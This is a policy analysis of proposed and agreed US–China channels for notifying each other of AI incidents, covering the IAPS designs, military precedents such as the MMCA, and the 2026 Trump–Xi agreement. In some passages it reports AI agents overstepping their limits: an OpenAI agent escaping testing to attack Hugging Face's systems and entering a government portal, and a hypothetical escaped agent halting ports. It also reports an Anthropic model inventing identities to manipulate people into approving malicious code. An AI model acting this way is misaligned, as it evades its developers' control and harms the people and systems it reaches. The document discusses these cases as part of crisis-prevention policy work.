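The two sides tried to arrange a call five times and succeeded twice, counting the reported attempts in August 2022 as one. In both successful calls, China got the assurance it wanted that it was not about to be attacked, and it had requested one of those calls itself. Wei declined a US call just after the United States had shot down a Chinese aircraft. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give little reason to expect China to answer when only the United States needs the call.

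The real success rate may well be higher, because successful calls often stay secret. The Pentagon made Wei's refusal public within days. Milley's staff issued a press release about his first call with Li in 2019, but his memo mentions no press release for the calls of October 2020 and January 2021, which became notorious only when *Peril* was published. Other calls may have calmed a crisis without ever becoming public.

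Some failures are hidden too. The call that Milley sought in November 2020 is publicly known only because he later had to defend his other two calls. The two governments could make an AI channel easier to judge by publishing how many urgent messages each side sent in a year and how many the other answered, without revealing their contents.

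## Two detailed designs: a notification channel and a standing dialogue

China has sometimes let specialists keep talking while its ministers refused to meet. Two designs that IAPS published in 2026 rely on this kind of contact. In one, Koh and Elmgren propose a voluntary channel through which the two governments would tell each other about urgent AI incidents. In the other, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which officials would meet regularly to prepare for such incidents and review them afterwards. The channel could operate inside the dialogue or alongside it.

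Both designs were meant for talks the US and China were already arranging. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected that within four to eight weeks the two sides would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

### A channel for technical facts

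Koh and Elmgren would limit the channel to the United States and China, because those two lead in frontier AI and each additional member would bring its own agenda. The channel would carry only technical information about incidents. Participation would be voluntary, and neither government would accept an enforceable commitment or gain an advantage over the other. The governments would formally recognise the channel, with provisions for renewal and funding, and could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

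Staff would also exchange routine messages to keep the channel in working order. These messages would have to be about something other than AI incidents, because few events meet Koh and Elmgren's definition of one. A channel restricted to such emergencies might carry even less traffic than the few cyber notices that pass through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

The design's three tiers could provide for this. They govern when the two governments use the channel and how it works in each case. Koh and Elmgren do not define the tiers in their preview, but they draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. If each tier matches one of these, the channel would be useful in quiet months, at the start of an emergency and in the days that follow.

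The Frontier Model Forum's slides for NIST describe information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments that helps all of them learn and prevent harm. A developer might brief an agency on a model's new capability or on early results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Between governments, Beijing might describe a method that criminals were using to hijack AI agents, which would be useful to Washington without embarrassing anyone in Beijing.

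Koh and Elmgren prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", because "reporting" suggests a regulator who can demand the information. In the port case, the notification would be the message that lists the network addresses the agent is using.

Response is the hardest function for the channel to serve, because a channel that only carries messages cannot contain the agent. But Beijing could use it to tell Washington which servers it had disconnected, and Washington could reply that the agent had since moved to others.

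Koh and Elmgren also want a standard template for notifications, and suggest starting from existing frameworks such as the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's framework has 29 data elements at its core, and a committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC has been turning it into a draft standard, according to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*. China does not belong to the OECD but takes part in ISO, so its officials may find the ISO version easier to accept. A form with 29 fields would suit a catalogue of past incidents better than a notification sent in the first hour of a new one. The template could require four or five fields immediately and leave the rest for later.

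After the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel, IAPS published another memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*. It again recommends a standard template and specifies that the messages should be text.

### Who would send and receive the messages

Koh and Elmgren suggest, for example, that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has duty officers and procedures that the AI channel could copy. CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier developers and has agreements with the major American ones to evaluate their models before release.

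An American "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The nuclear center's director also comes from the State Department, and its deputy is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force.

For China, the example host is the foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart and has experience of AI diplomacy. Sun Xiaobo, the head of its arms control department, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. But the ministry lacks technical expertise, while the CAC issues the rules for AI and oversees the security assessments that models must pass before release, so Koh and Elmgren also consider making the CAC the lead host.

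Koh and Elmgren value the CAC because it is close to the top leadership and can pass a notification to technical staff "without first traveling up the political chain". The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) has lacked the second advantage, and the CAC's place in the hierarchy does not guarantee it. The CAC is a Communist Party organ as well as a state body, and its officials have as much reason as PLA officers to wait for instructions before telling Americans about a Chinese failure. Koh and Elmgren want it to take part under its state name, which would look better in Washington but would not change whom its officials answer to. A standing order from the leadership that lets duty officers send the first form on their own authority would matter more than the choice of agency.

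Splitting the job between diplomats and technicians also creates a handover on each side. In the port case, an engineer at CAISI would brief a State Department officer, who would write to a Chinese diplomat, who would have to find someone at the CAC. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society, a New York-based institute, gives this kind of fragmentation as one reason political will may not lead to working cooperation. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". One remedy would be for CAISI and the CAC to receive every message at the same time as the diplomats.

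### A dialogue to prepare for incidents

The United States and China must agree on what the form is for before a duty officer can fill it in. Godek and Elmgren propose a U.S.–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue to reach that agreement. Its four functions range from shared definitions to reviews after an incident.

A coordinating group would run the dialogue under representatives the two governments appoint, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level talks of the Obama years. Subgroups, each with its own lead agencies, would do the detailed work. They should include technical officials, people from industry, and both military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. Industry members matter because a company's engineers would be the first to understand most incidents, and officials who had already met them would know whom to call.

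Godek and Elmgren would introduce the dialogue in phases. Its functions have a natural order, since the two sides cannot write a notification procedure until they agree on what an incident is. Reviews would have to wait for an incident, a near miss or an exercise. But talks on definitions could easily take years, so it would be safer to give the duty officers a rough trigger in the first months and let the subgroup on definitions improve it later.

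The notification channel's main gap is the lack of a review after incidents. After the Hainan collision, Chinese officials had no such review in which to correct the PLA's first report. A closed meeting of engineers a month after the cranes stopped would give Chinese officials a less public place to say that the company's first account had been wrong.

Godek and Elmgren would leave "military AI issues in the physical world" to the existing defence channels: the DTL, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). Officers who know about ships and airspace would then handle the stray American drone in the South China Sea. This avoids building a second military line, but they would have to rely on the DTL, which involves written requests and on which calls have gone unanswered. Participants in the dialogue could at least ask the MMCA's officers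 to agree on how either navy would report an uncrewed craft that had stopped obeying orders.

The boundary is less clear for software. A PLA AI agent that escaped into civilian networks would be a military system without a physical body, but it could still stop cranes. The military cybersecurity specialists in the subgroups would presumably deal with it, so they would need a way to reach their counterparts between meetings.

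### What the MMCA has and has not achieved

Godek and Elmgren chose the MMCA as a model because it has lasted. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue on shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in attending.

The two militaries signed the agreement in January 1998, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. It followed a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96. It provides for two working group meetings and one plenary session a year, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). Neither government seems to publish a count of the meetings since 1998, but recent meetings have kept closely to this schedule.

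| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 November 2024 | Qingdao | Working group and annual plenary |
| April 2025 | Shanghai | Working group |
| 18–20 November 2025 | Hawaii | Working-level talks |
| 28–29 May 2026 | Honolulu | Working group |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Shanghai | Second working group and annual session |

The talks have not always taken place on schedule. The PLA did not attend in December 2020, and China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The South China Morning Post reported that an American major general and a Chinese rear admiral led the delegations in Qingdao in 2024. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* describes the April 2025 round as the first working-level military talks of Trump's second term.

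The meetings have produced less than their regularity might suggest. The most concrete result connected with them is the 2014 rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which the officers review each year. According to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the officers agreed in May 2026 that good communication helps frontline troops act professionally and avoid miscalculation. Neither that article nor China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), which covers the November meeting, mentions a new rule.

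Critics compare the MMCA unfavourably with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow. Doshi (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, called the MMCA and the later rules less binding, detailed, operational and effective, and concluded that three decades of work on US–China mechanisms had produced "little utility". The International Crisis Group discussed the MMCA and the 2014 rules under the heading "Falling short of potential".

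Pacific Forum (2021) offers a better explanation than weak drafting. The MMCA originally lacked detailed protocols, but by 2021 detailed rules existed and the problem had become conflicting incentives. The United States wants encounters at sea to be safe and predictable, while China wants American ships and aircraft to stay away. More meetings cannot resolve that conflict. The record of risky Chinese interceptions is therefore poor evidence against dialogues in general, since the pilots were probably following a policy they understood.

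According to Pacific Forum, talks on crisis communication can be useful when rules are missing and when common interests encourage both sides to enforce and refine them. AI clearly meets the first condition, because the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for it. It meets the second for most accidents and crimes, since an escaped agent could damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones. The two sides' interests diverge when a notice would reveal a national weakness or a company's secrets. An AI dialogue therefore has a better chance than the MMCA of changing what people do, but mainly for incidents that neither government wanted.

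### Whether civilian agencies would stay in touch

Koh and Elmgren want civilian hosts because military institutions may be especially sensitive to political disputes. They concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to such disputes.

The suspension of climate talks in August 2022 is strong evidence that civilian status would give a channel little protection. The MMCA, meanwhile, met in the same month of 2024 that the Chinese defence minister declined to see Lloyd Austin. Whether a contact survives seems to depend at least as much on the participants' rank and the subject of the dispute as on whether they are civilian or military.

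Still, Beijing has a habit of withholding military talks, though not yet civilian AI talks. That could change quickly if American officials started to describe the channel as a prize, and announcing it at a presidential summit is a step in that direction.

A stronger argument for civilian hosts is that they would have the relevant information. The Pentagon does not regulate AI companies, and an American officer who was alerted to a runaway commercial model would have to call CAISI anyway. CNAS (2024) made a similar case for the first round of US–China AI talks, since testing, evaluation and safety mostly concern civilian uses of AI.

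The design could also limit the damage from a suspension. A government can show anger by publicly cancelling a meeting, and it loses little by doing so. If the notification link had its own staff and founding document, officials could cancel the dialogue and keep the link running. Koh and Elmgren leave open whether the link should sit within the dialogue or alongside it, and this is a good reason to put it alongside. Separation has limits, though. By their account, China never formally suspended the DTL in 2022, but cancelling the talks around it made it "effectively unusable". Messages are most likely to continue when both governments would miss them. Russia, for example, went on exchanging launch notices with Washington after suspending the New START treaty.

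### Incidents that a state may have caused

Koh and Elmgren would confine the channel to risks both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. They would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere, and they rule out using the channel for attribution, exchanging intelligence or arguing about AI policy.

One objection is that this excludes the most dangerous cases. A malfunction that both sides recognise as one is much less likely to start a war than a belief in Washington that the PLA attacked US ports, yet the rules would seem to rule out using the channel when Washington believes that.

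The exclusion covers only incidents that somebody has already attributed to a state, so the stopped cranes would still qualify for the channel on the first morning, as would most events that might be either an accident or an attack. The channel is meant for accidents that Washington might mistake for attacks. After a deliberate attack, Beijing would already know what had happened, and a technical message would not clear anything up, just as Washington's warning to Moscow did not in 2016.

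Leaving attribution out also avoids disputes over what a government intended, because a list of network addresses does not raise that question. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

Suppose that on the fifth day, while the agent is still spreading, American intelligence agencies conclude that the PLA was responsible after all. Under a strict reading, American staff should stop using the channel, even though the ports still need help from the people who can reach the servers in Shenzhen. Beijing would also infer from the silence that an accusation was coming. The two governments should agree that a technical exchange, once open, stays open until the damage stops, whatever either says about blame.

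The exclusion also means that a government could carry out an attack and send a notice calling it a malfunction, and a voluntary channel provides no means of checking the notice. A false notice would still be risky for the sender, because it would have to include technical details that American engineers could compare with their own logs. It might also help those engineers despite the lie, if it told them how to block the agent.

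### What Beijing might ask for

American officials also worry that China would seek concessions in exchange for joining. Koh and Elmgren acknowledge that it has done so with earlier mechanisms and might do so again. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to be similarly worried about AI crises, because neither would then have a reason to use the channel as leverage in wider negotiations.

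They see signs that this is happening. They think the Trump administration's approach changed after Anthropic, an American developer, released its Mythos model only to a limited group. The president then signed an executive order on the oversight of frontier models. In China, Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, and recently singled out "technological loss of control". Mythos also alarmed China's AI risk experts.

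Chinese institutions have taken practical steps as well as making speeches. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) records that a national standards committee drafted a guide to emergency response for generative AI services by December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. In September 2024, prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed an international call for institutions for AI emergency preparedness. A standards committee does not decide foreign policy, but China probably would not have written the guide if nobody there expected emergencies.

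An American accident is another source of worry. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IAPS calls it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from beginning to end against its developer's intentions. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason why talks have become more vital. Beijing could now reasonably think that it would be the one waiting for the United States to send a notice.

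Shared worry would help, but it does not stop governments from bargaining, because the side that seems less eager for a deal usually does better. China has used this tactic in military talks even though a collision would endanger its own pilots. The AI channel is better protected by having so little to bargain over. It is voluntary and requires neither government to give up anything, and Koh and Elmgren describe it as among the lowest-cost instruments available.

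Negotiators can also exclude contentious subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. They want a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation. In 2024, CNAS expected that neither side could entirely avoid such subjects, including export controls, and advised officials to move past them quickly. These subjects would be more likely to come up in the standing dialogue than through the notification channel, because regular meetings about each country's AI governance would give Beijing repeated opportunities to bring up chips.

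The first real test went better than the sceptics might have expected. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal when he suggested an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later, ABC News reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel. Beijing may still have got something in return, since the agreement came with others on trade and military contacts. A government can also demand concessions after the channel opens by threatening to stop answering.

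### What the governments would know

Neither design works if officials have nothing to report. Koh and Elmgren concede that domestic reporting is weak, but argue that building a channel also takes time, so waiting for mature reporting systems may mean having no channel when one is needed. They would work on the channel and the reporting systems at the same time.

China has the stricter rules. Besides reporting illegal content, providers of generative AI must promptly stop any misuse of a model that they discover and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Rules on synthetic media require reports to the CAC itself. This is another argument for having the CAC at the Chinese end of the channel, because some of the reports already arrive there. If criminals hijacked the agent in Shenzhen, the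 company would probably have to report misuse. If the agent escaped by itself, a lawyer could argue that nobody had misused anything. (Chinese cybersecurity rules, which the institute did not list, might still apply.)

The United States relies more on companies' goodwill. CAISI can evaluate models because companies agreed to it, and most technical expertise remains inside a handful of companies, according to CNAS (2025). Some states have begun to pass laws on frontier developers, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. IAPS has proposed a single standard for reporting under those laws and the European Union's code of practice, covering the risks of models that companies use internally. Internal use matters because developers run their most capable models for weeks before releasing them, and the Hugging Face incident began in testing.

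Even good reporting rules may be too slow. Companies that sign the European code must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's later edition. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. This timetable suits a careful investigation, but if a company took the full two days, the American ports would sit idle for a weekend before its own government learned whose agent was responsible. The two governments could require their own companies to give first notice much sooner, perhaps within an hour or two, whenever an agent has reached computers outside its owner's control.

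A foreign channel could also discourage domestic reporting. An American developer that would otherwise tell CAISI voluntarily about a frightening failure has a reason to stay quiet if the State Department may forward the details to Beijing. So does a Chinese company that expects its regulator to tell Washington. Koh and Elmgren's limit to technical facts helps, because a company would be more likely to cooperate if the form asked for the agent's behaviour and how to block it, but not for the company's name or how it built the model.

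Some notices do not depend on the company, because the victim's government can send the first one. The channel is therefore worth having before domestic reporting improves, at least for incidents with visible victims. It would help much less with a stolen copy of a frontier model, which might sit on someone's computers for months before anyone outside the developer learned of the theft.

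## The incident channel agreed in 2026

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents 27 months later, and nearly all the progress came in the last five of those months. Each government described the new dialogue and channel in three sentences, which don't answer most of the questions the IAPS designs were meant to settle.

### From Geneva to Beijing

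American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 but never held a second round. The Trump administration had no AI dialogue with China until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017, amid alarm in both countries over Anthropic's Mythos model. He and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. They also adopted the aim of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have since used to explain why they discuss AI with Washington. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the summit had helped put AI into "a more pragmatic framework", and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

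Bessent had expected the two sides to be discussing a protocol within eight weeks, but it took them four months. In July, Reuters reported that they would meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the invitation. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls on Chinese AI whatever the two sides discussed, and more controls followed in November.

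Each government suspected that warnings about AI were meant to help the other. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed the fear of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. The Chinese leadership and state media called the warnings from Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" meant to help the United States win. The two governments agreed on an incident channel within weeks.

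A government can want a warning about a runaway agent without believing that AI might destroy humanity, and by September there had been real incidents. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal in June. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

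### A proposal at the trade talks

Bessent suggested an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September at trade talks in New York, the eighth round of the two countries' economic consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade with the United States, headed the Chinese delegation. The agenda also included tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council.

China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). By this count, the Geneva talks belong to a different series. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, terms that Chinese officials use for many meetings.

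The subjects were somewhat clearer. Officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The leaders' agreement handled the two separately, through a dialogue and a channel.

The two governments probably added AI to the trade talks because it was convenient. Bessent and He already met regularly and could speak for their leaders, and Xi was due in Washington three days later. Only five days passed between Bessent's proposal and the White House's announcement. The governments don't seem to have tried to choose duty officers, write a form or test a connection in that time, which was hardly long enough to do so.

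### The American and Chinese texts

On Friday 25 September the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, published an essay by Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy about a summit that had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House did not announce the agreement until late that night, when it issued a fact sheet. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, confirmed it on Saturday.

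The table compares the passages on AI that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from the two statements.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its task | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
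| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The White House and State Council sentences match almost clause for clause, so the wording was evidently negotiated. The small differences don't look like disagreements. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the State Council wrote that the two sides had agreed to create it, perhaps because Beijing regarded the New York meeting as part of the trade talks. The White House set a deadline, which an October meeting would have met, and the State Council named a month.

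The two governments made very modest promises. They will exchange views in the dialogue, which doesn't require them to agree on anything, and they will establish the channel, but they set no deadline for doing so. Neither government promised to send a message over the channel or to answer one. In that respect the agreement resembles the 1963 hotline memorandum more than the 1971 accidents agreement, although even the 1963 text required prompt delivery of messages.

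Neither text mentions misuse, though both leaders' teams had seemed to want it covered and it would have been easy to include. Bessent's protocol in May was about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xi told Trump during the September visit that they should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The term "incidents" is broad enough to cover misuse if both sides want it to.

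### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

Trump had recently announced that he disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and preferred "super intelligence". The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council kept writing "AI", as did the official news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

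The difference is probably harmless for now, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI. But researchers have long used the word more narrowly, for a system that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. The Shenzhen company's agent, which does a network engineer's job without supervision, doesn't meet that definition. A Chinese official who did not want to answer a message about it could say that the channel was only for superintelligence, and an American official could say the same about an agent from a company in California.

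The two governments could prevent this by adding one sentence to the channel's procedures stating that both names refer to the same systems. The sentence would also help translators, who would otherwise have to choose a Chinese term for "SI incident" during an emergency.

### What the agreement leaves open

On the day of the announcement, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Earlier agreements included more of these details from the start, though governments often leave them for later.

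| Question | 1971 accidents agreement | 2015 cyber agreement | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles messages? | The two governments, mainly over the leaders' hotline | Named ministries and agencies | Not stated |
| What is the trigger? | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Malicious cyber activity | An "incident", undefined |
| How fast? | Immediately | Promptly, with guidelines on timing three months later | Not stated |
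| What follows? | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless | The government asked for help cooperates, limits the harm and reports on progress | Not stated |

The 2015 agreement is the fairer comparison because the White House also announced it in a fact sheet at the end of a visit by Xi. So the format does not explain why the 2026 text contains so little. In 2015 American officials had pressed for an agreement for months, backed by the threat of sanctions, whereas in 2026 Bessent had less than a week.

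Staffing may be the hardest issue to settle on the American side. The Treasury proposed the channel but does not test AI models. CAISI does, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. Bessent had spoken openly of differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over those restrictions, though he played them down in November. Bessent would therefore need technical staff from a department whose head he had disagreed with. Chinese officials, meanwhile, would be sending details of their AI failures to the department that decides which chips China may buy. Having the State Department run the American end, as Koh and Elmgren suggest, would partly separate the channel from export controls, but the engineers reading the messages would still work for Lutnick.

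China's commerce ministry reported the first exchange, and its foreign ministry has since answered questions about the dialogue. Neither ministry regulates AI, and there is no public evidence that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which does, is involved.

Bessent's description partly indicates the threshold. In November, according to EconoTimes's paraphrase, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". This makes the model's owner responsible for the warning, which is sensible when the owner knows first. In the case of the stopped cranes, however, Washington would know before Beijing and would need to send a message about somebody else's model.

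It can also be unclear which country should report an incident. The company in Shenzhen might have built its agent on a model that an American developer released for anyone to download. The responsibility could then fall to China, because a Chinese company was running the agent, or to the United States, because an American company trained the model. A rule based on who operates the system would be easier to apply than one based on who built it. The operator can shut the agent down, which the developer of a downloadable model usually can't do.

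A deadline for replies would need two parts, a short limit for confirming receipt and a longer one for explaining the incident. A duty officer can confirm within minutes that a message has arrived and that someone is looking into it, but engineers may take days to find out what an agent has done. Confirming receipt commits Beijing to nothing, so its leaders could approve such replies in advance. Washington could then treat the silence that follows as ordinary delay, at least for a few hours.

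The duties after an alert matter most for the ports. If the agreement required only a warning, Beijing could comply fully by telling Washington that an agent had escaped, then return to its own investigation while the agent spread. A duty to stop the agent, similar to the one in the 1971 agreement, would close this gap. It might require a government to cut off the servers running the agent, if its own laws allow that.

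### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave a few more details on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said that Trump had directed the dialogue and that the two countries planned a channel for rapid warnings of serious incidents. The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them.

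Assessment before deployment is a useful subject because testing can reveal a model's failures before it is used in a setting such as a port. However, officials might come to assume that incidents begin only after deployment, although the Hugging Face incident began in testing.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a specific definition.

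Bessent said on CNBC the next day that, as one guardrail, the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act by itself in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

If both militaries keep this promise, the channel will carry fewer alarming messages. But the promise could make some messages harder to send. Suppose an American autonomous craft in the South China Sea loses contact with its operators and fires on a Chinese ship. If the Pentagon explained that nobody ordered the shot, it would be denying a deliberate attack but inviting the accusation that the United States had broken its promise about human control. The two governments should agree in advance that a malfunction, if promptly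 reported, does not by itself break the promise. Otherwise officers might be tempted to say nothing, or to claim that a person had made the decision.

The leaders' public remarks in Shenzhen showed that they were far apart on anything broader than an incident channel. Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi asked for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). An incident channel suits both positions because it involves only the two countries and places no restrictions on anyone. It will therefore disappoint people who want the governments to limit what their companies build.

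### Whether the channel exists yet

The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent gave his speech. The exchange due that month had not taken place by 17 November. Bessent is not reported to have mentioned a session of the dialogue or a working channel in his interview on 20 November, after he returned from Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials met in the last ten days of the month.

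They may not have needed to, because neither text lists who should take part in the next exchange. The governments could decide that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted. That would comply with the wording of the agreement, but the presidents had an hour and also had to cover trade and Iran, so they cannot have had much time to discuss message formats.

Other arrangements give a rough idea of how long the channel might take to open. The leaders' hotline of 1998 and the DTL of 2008 both carried a first call within about two months of the signing, but negotiators had finished their work before the signing. In 2015, as in 2026, the announcement came first, and the cybercrime hotline opened about eleven months later. The Board of Trade, a body for managing tariffs that grew out of the May 2026 summit, held its first meeting six months after the summit, by video on 13 November (Ng,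 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the Board's pace the AI channel would start work in March 2027, and at the cybercrime hotline's pace in August. A delay until spring would therefore not show that either government had lost interest, though a delay beyond the end of 2027 would be harder to excuse.

The governments could set up a temporary channel much sooner. Two monitored email addresses and two telephone numbers would be enough until the proper link was ready, much as cyber officials used temporary addresses in 2016.

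### Reciprocity and the habit of talking

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay for IST, emphasizes regular talks before the first emergency. By that standard, the two countries have barely started. They held one official meeting on AI in 2024 and another in September 2026, and they promised only one more in the 2026 texts. Making the talks a habit would require a regular schedule like the MMCA's.

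Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful about the summit as a whole. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized". This is a fair reading of what the two leaders intended. Whether they succeed depends on working-level officials having something to do, and nobody has yet said who those officials will be for AI.

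The Chinese government has also attached conditions, though in general terms. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue, which looked closer to the American model of AI governance, marked a change in China's position. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that the United Nations should still be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China was also willing to talk to the United States, as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

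So Beijing sees the dialogue as a supplement with a limited purpose. That is good for an incident channel, which works best when it does not have to settle how the world should govern AI. It also means Beijing could drop the dialogue without abandoning its policy.

Reciprocity could cause trouble. The failures that drew attention in the summer of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that pattern continued, a rule that bound both governments equally would have Washington sending most of the messages. American critics would then complain that the United States was confessing its failures to a rival and learning nothing in return, and they would readily believe that China was hiding its own. Beijing might also take reciprocity to mean that it should get something for its cooperation, such as better chips. The safest version is for both sides to report the same kinds of events,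 however many each has, though this would still look unfair in Washington in a year when American companies had many more failures.

### A trade dispute or a chip dispute

The AI talks began inside the trade talks, so a trade dispute could damage them, and one may come soon. At the September summit the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce. A more cautious and probably more reliable Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, describes the truce's future as a matter for the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

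The lapsed cyber dialogue and the climate talks that China suspended in 2022 are discouraging precedents. But unlike climate officials or admirals, trade negotiators have more to discuss during a trade dispute. Trump escalated the trade war in 2025, and by September 2026 the two sides had held eight rounds of consultations. New tariffs might even cause Bessent and He to meet sooner, and they could discuss AI then if it stays on the agenda. The AI dialogue could therefore last longer as part of the trade talks than it would under the foreign ministries or the armed forces.

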